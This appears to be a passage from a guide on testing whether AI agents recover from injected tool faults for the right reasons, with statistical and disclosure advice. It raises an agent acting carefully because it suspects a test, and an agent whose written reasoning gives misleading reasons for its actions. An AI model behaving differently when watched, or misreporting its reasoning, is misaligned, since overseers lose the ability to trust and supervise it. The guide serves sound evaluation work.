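The harness might still be making the second call, which the harness log would confirm or rule out. A may also have responded to a cue that the evaluator failed to remove. B's drop to 15% shows that the evaluator removed the evidence B relied on, but A might rely on something else. The easiest further test is to count how often A calls the price tool twice in the clean runs the evaluator already has. If A does so in about 80% of them, a hidden cue isn't needed to explain its behavior.

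B's recoveries from stale fares depend on evidence, and its response still works in most cases when a second call doesn't help. Several explanations remain that would make this less impressive:

| Explanation still open for B | Test that could remove it |
|---|---|
| It rejects any fare with an old date, even when the date is right. | Ask for last week's fares. |
| It fixes false confirmations by habit, for example by sending bookings twice. | Count repeated bookings in clean runs. Then make the look-up show the missing booking as present and see whether B still books again. |
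| Its developer trained it on false confirmations. | Ask the developer, and write a new kind of fault that B cannot have met. |
| The test prompt tells it to check dates. | Use the live prompt. |
| It is careful because it suspects a test. | Tell B in a random half of the runs that it is in a benchmark, and compare its test results with logs from live use. |

The habit of booking twice is easy to overlook. The evaluator removed the evidence only for stale fares, so B's 55% on the new family shows that B recovers there, but not why.

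An operator might still prefer A. If every live fault cleared on a second call, A would do at least about as well as B, whatever its reasons. But suppose a share q of the live faults are persistent. Using the rates in the table, B overtakes A when

0.75(1 − q) + 0.60q > 0.80(1 − q) + 0.10q,

which happens once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. An operator who doesn't know that persistent faults are rarer than that has a practical reason to choose B.

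### From results to claims

The table gives the strongest claim that each pattern of results supports. The evaluator should set numerical limits for "holds" and "falls" before the first run.

| Evidence removed | Fault made persistent | New fault family | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | The agent recovers from this fault at this rate under test conditions. |
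| Recovery holds | Recovery falls | Any result | The agent recovers mainly through a routine that suits faults a retry can clear. |
| Recovery falls | Recovery falls | Any result | The agent responds to evidence of the fault, but its response suits only the version that clears. |
| Recovery falls | Recovery holds | Recovery falls | The agent's recovery from the familiar fault depends on evidence and fits the fault. It does not extend to the new family. |
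| Recovery falls | Recovery holds | Recovery holds, with evidence present | The same claim for the familiar fault. The agent also recovers from the new family, for reasons not yet known. |
| Recovery falls | Recovery holds | Recovery holds, but falls when the evaluator removes the evidence | The agent recovers for the right reasons from the familiar fault and from this new family. |

A belongs in the second row and B in the fifth. The claims in the last four rows also require the agent to leave correct values alone after a harmless change, such as reordered fields.

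### When the results conflict

Suppose that in most of its recoveries, B writes that $210 "seems too low for this route", and it never mentions the update time. The fare was also $210 when the evaluator removed the evidence, and B accepted it in most of those runs, so the low price can't explain the 60-point difference. B's behaviour is sound, but its written reasoning is misleading.

The evaluator should report these as two findings. The claim about recovery holds because it is based on what B did when the evidence changed, but the claim that people can supervise B by reading its reasoning does not hold. If the operator plans to have a reviewer read that reasoning before each payment, B fails a requirement of the job even though it recovers well.

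If A writes "let me check that this fare is current" before each second call, and does so just as often in clean runs, the sentence is part of its routine, even though it sounds like a response to evidence.

Before calling any text misleading, the evaluator should check how the grader classified it. Pan and Pan cite work by Young in which changing the classifier alone reversed model rankings on the same data. A person should read a sample of the conflicting cases, since automatic judges agree less about an agent's behaviour than about its outcomes.

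Some conflicts need another test to resolve. If B recovers in the test but passes along stale fares in live logs, the evaluator should first check whether the agent could see the counterevidence before it acted in both settings. If it could, the evaluator should give the live results more weight. Failing to find an internal signal should not overturn B's behavioural result, because the signal may be somewhere the evaluator didn't look.

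### A minimum set of tests

The comparison that evaluators usually run first is also the most expensive to settle. A standard formula, which Kotawala uses, gives the number of paired tasks needed to detect a difference δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% error rate:

n ≈ 7.85 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²,

where d is the share of tasks on which the two outcomes differ. For the five-point gap between A and B, with d at 25%, this comes to about 780 tasks. For B's 60-point response to evidence, with d at 64%, it comes to about six. Nobody should rely on six tasks, because the formula assumes a larger sample, but a few dozen would be enough.

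With a small budget, the evaluator could run each of 40 varied tasks seven times per agent: two clean runs, one run of each faulted version in the table, and one with a harmless change. If 280 runs per agent is too many, it is better to cut tasks than versions. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a 20-task example in which a new method succeeds on eight tasks that the old one failed and fails on one that the old one solved. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 4% by the exact McNemar test.

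Small groups need suitable intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula, an average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives intervals that are too narrow. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It fails completely at the extremes. If B wrongly rejects a correct fare in none of 40 runs, the formula gives 0% with no uncertainty at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, whose upper limit after zero events in n runs is

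1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²).

For 40 runs this is about 9%, so B might still reject one correct fare in eleven.

With 40 tasks and the same underlying rates, B's Wilson intervals would be about 60% to 86% with evidence and 7% to 29% without it, so the evaluator could be confident that evidence affects B's behavior. For A, the interval for the effect of evidence would run from roughly −9 to 19 percentage points, which would not rule out a modest effect.

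### What to disclose

A reader should be able to check the verdict and see what would change it. The report should therefore give:

- the claim, the main comparison and the limits for "holds" and "falls", with the date the evaluator fixed them and any later changes;
- the model version, prompt, harness, temperature, retry settings, and limits on time and tool calls;
- the size of the original task pool, how many tasks the agent solved clean, and how it did on the excluded ones;
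- the number of tasks, templates, fault families and repeats;
- how many runs finished, in how many the fault took effect, and which runs the evaluator discarded;
- for each paired comparison, the number of tasks on which only one side recovered, with an interval;
- how often the agent failed honestly and how often it made up an answer;
- the grading rules, any judge's instructions, and its agreement with people;
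- what the developer disclosed about recovery training;
- the explanations that the tests did not rule out.

The report should also include mistakes made in the testing. Panthi and Abdelfattah discarded one set of runs after finding that only 58% of the faults had reached the intended tool, then corrected the procedure and ran it again. They also disclosed that they had seen the first results before settling the new plan. Readers need to know this because seeing results can influence the choice of a new test.

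For B, the verdict might read: "On 200 booking tasks that it solves when there are no faults, B recovered from stale fares in 75% of runs when evidence was visible and 15% when it was not. It recovered in 60% of runs when the fault persisted. We conclude that its recovery from stale fares depends mainly on evidence and usually fits the fault. B also recovered from 55% of false booking confirmations, but we have not tested why. Its written reasoning often gives the wrong reason for a correction, so reviewers should not rely on that reasoning."
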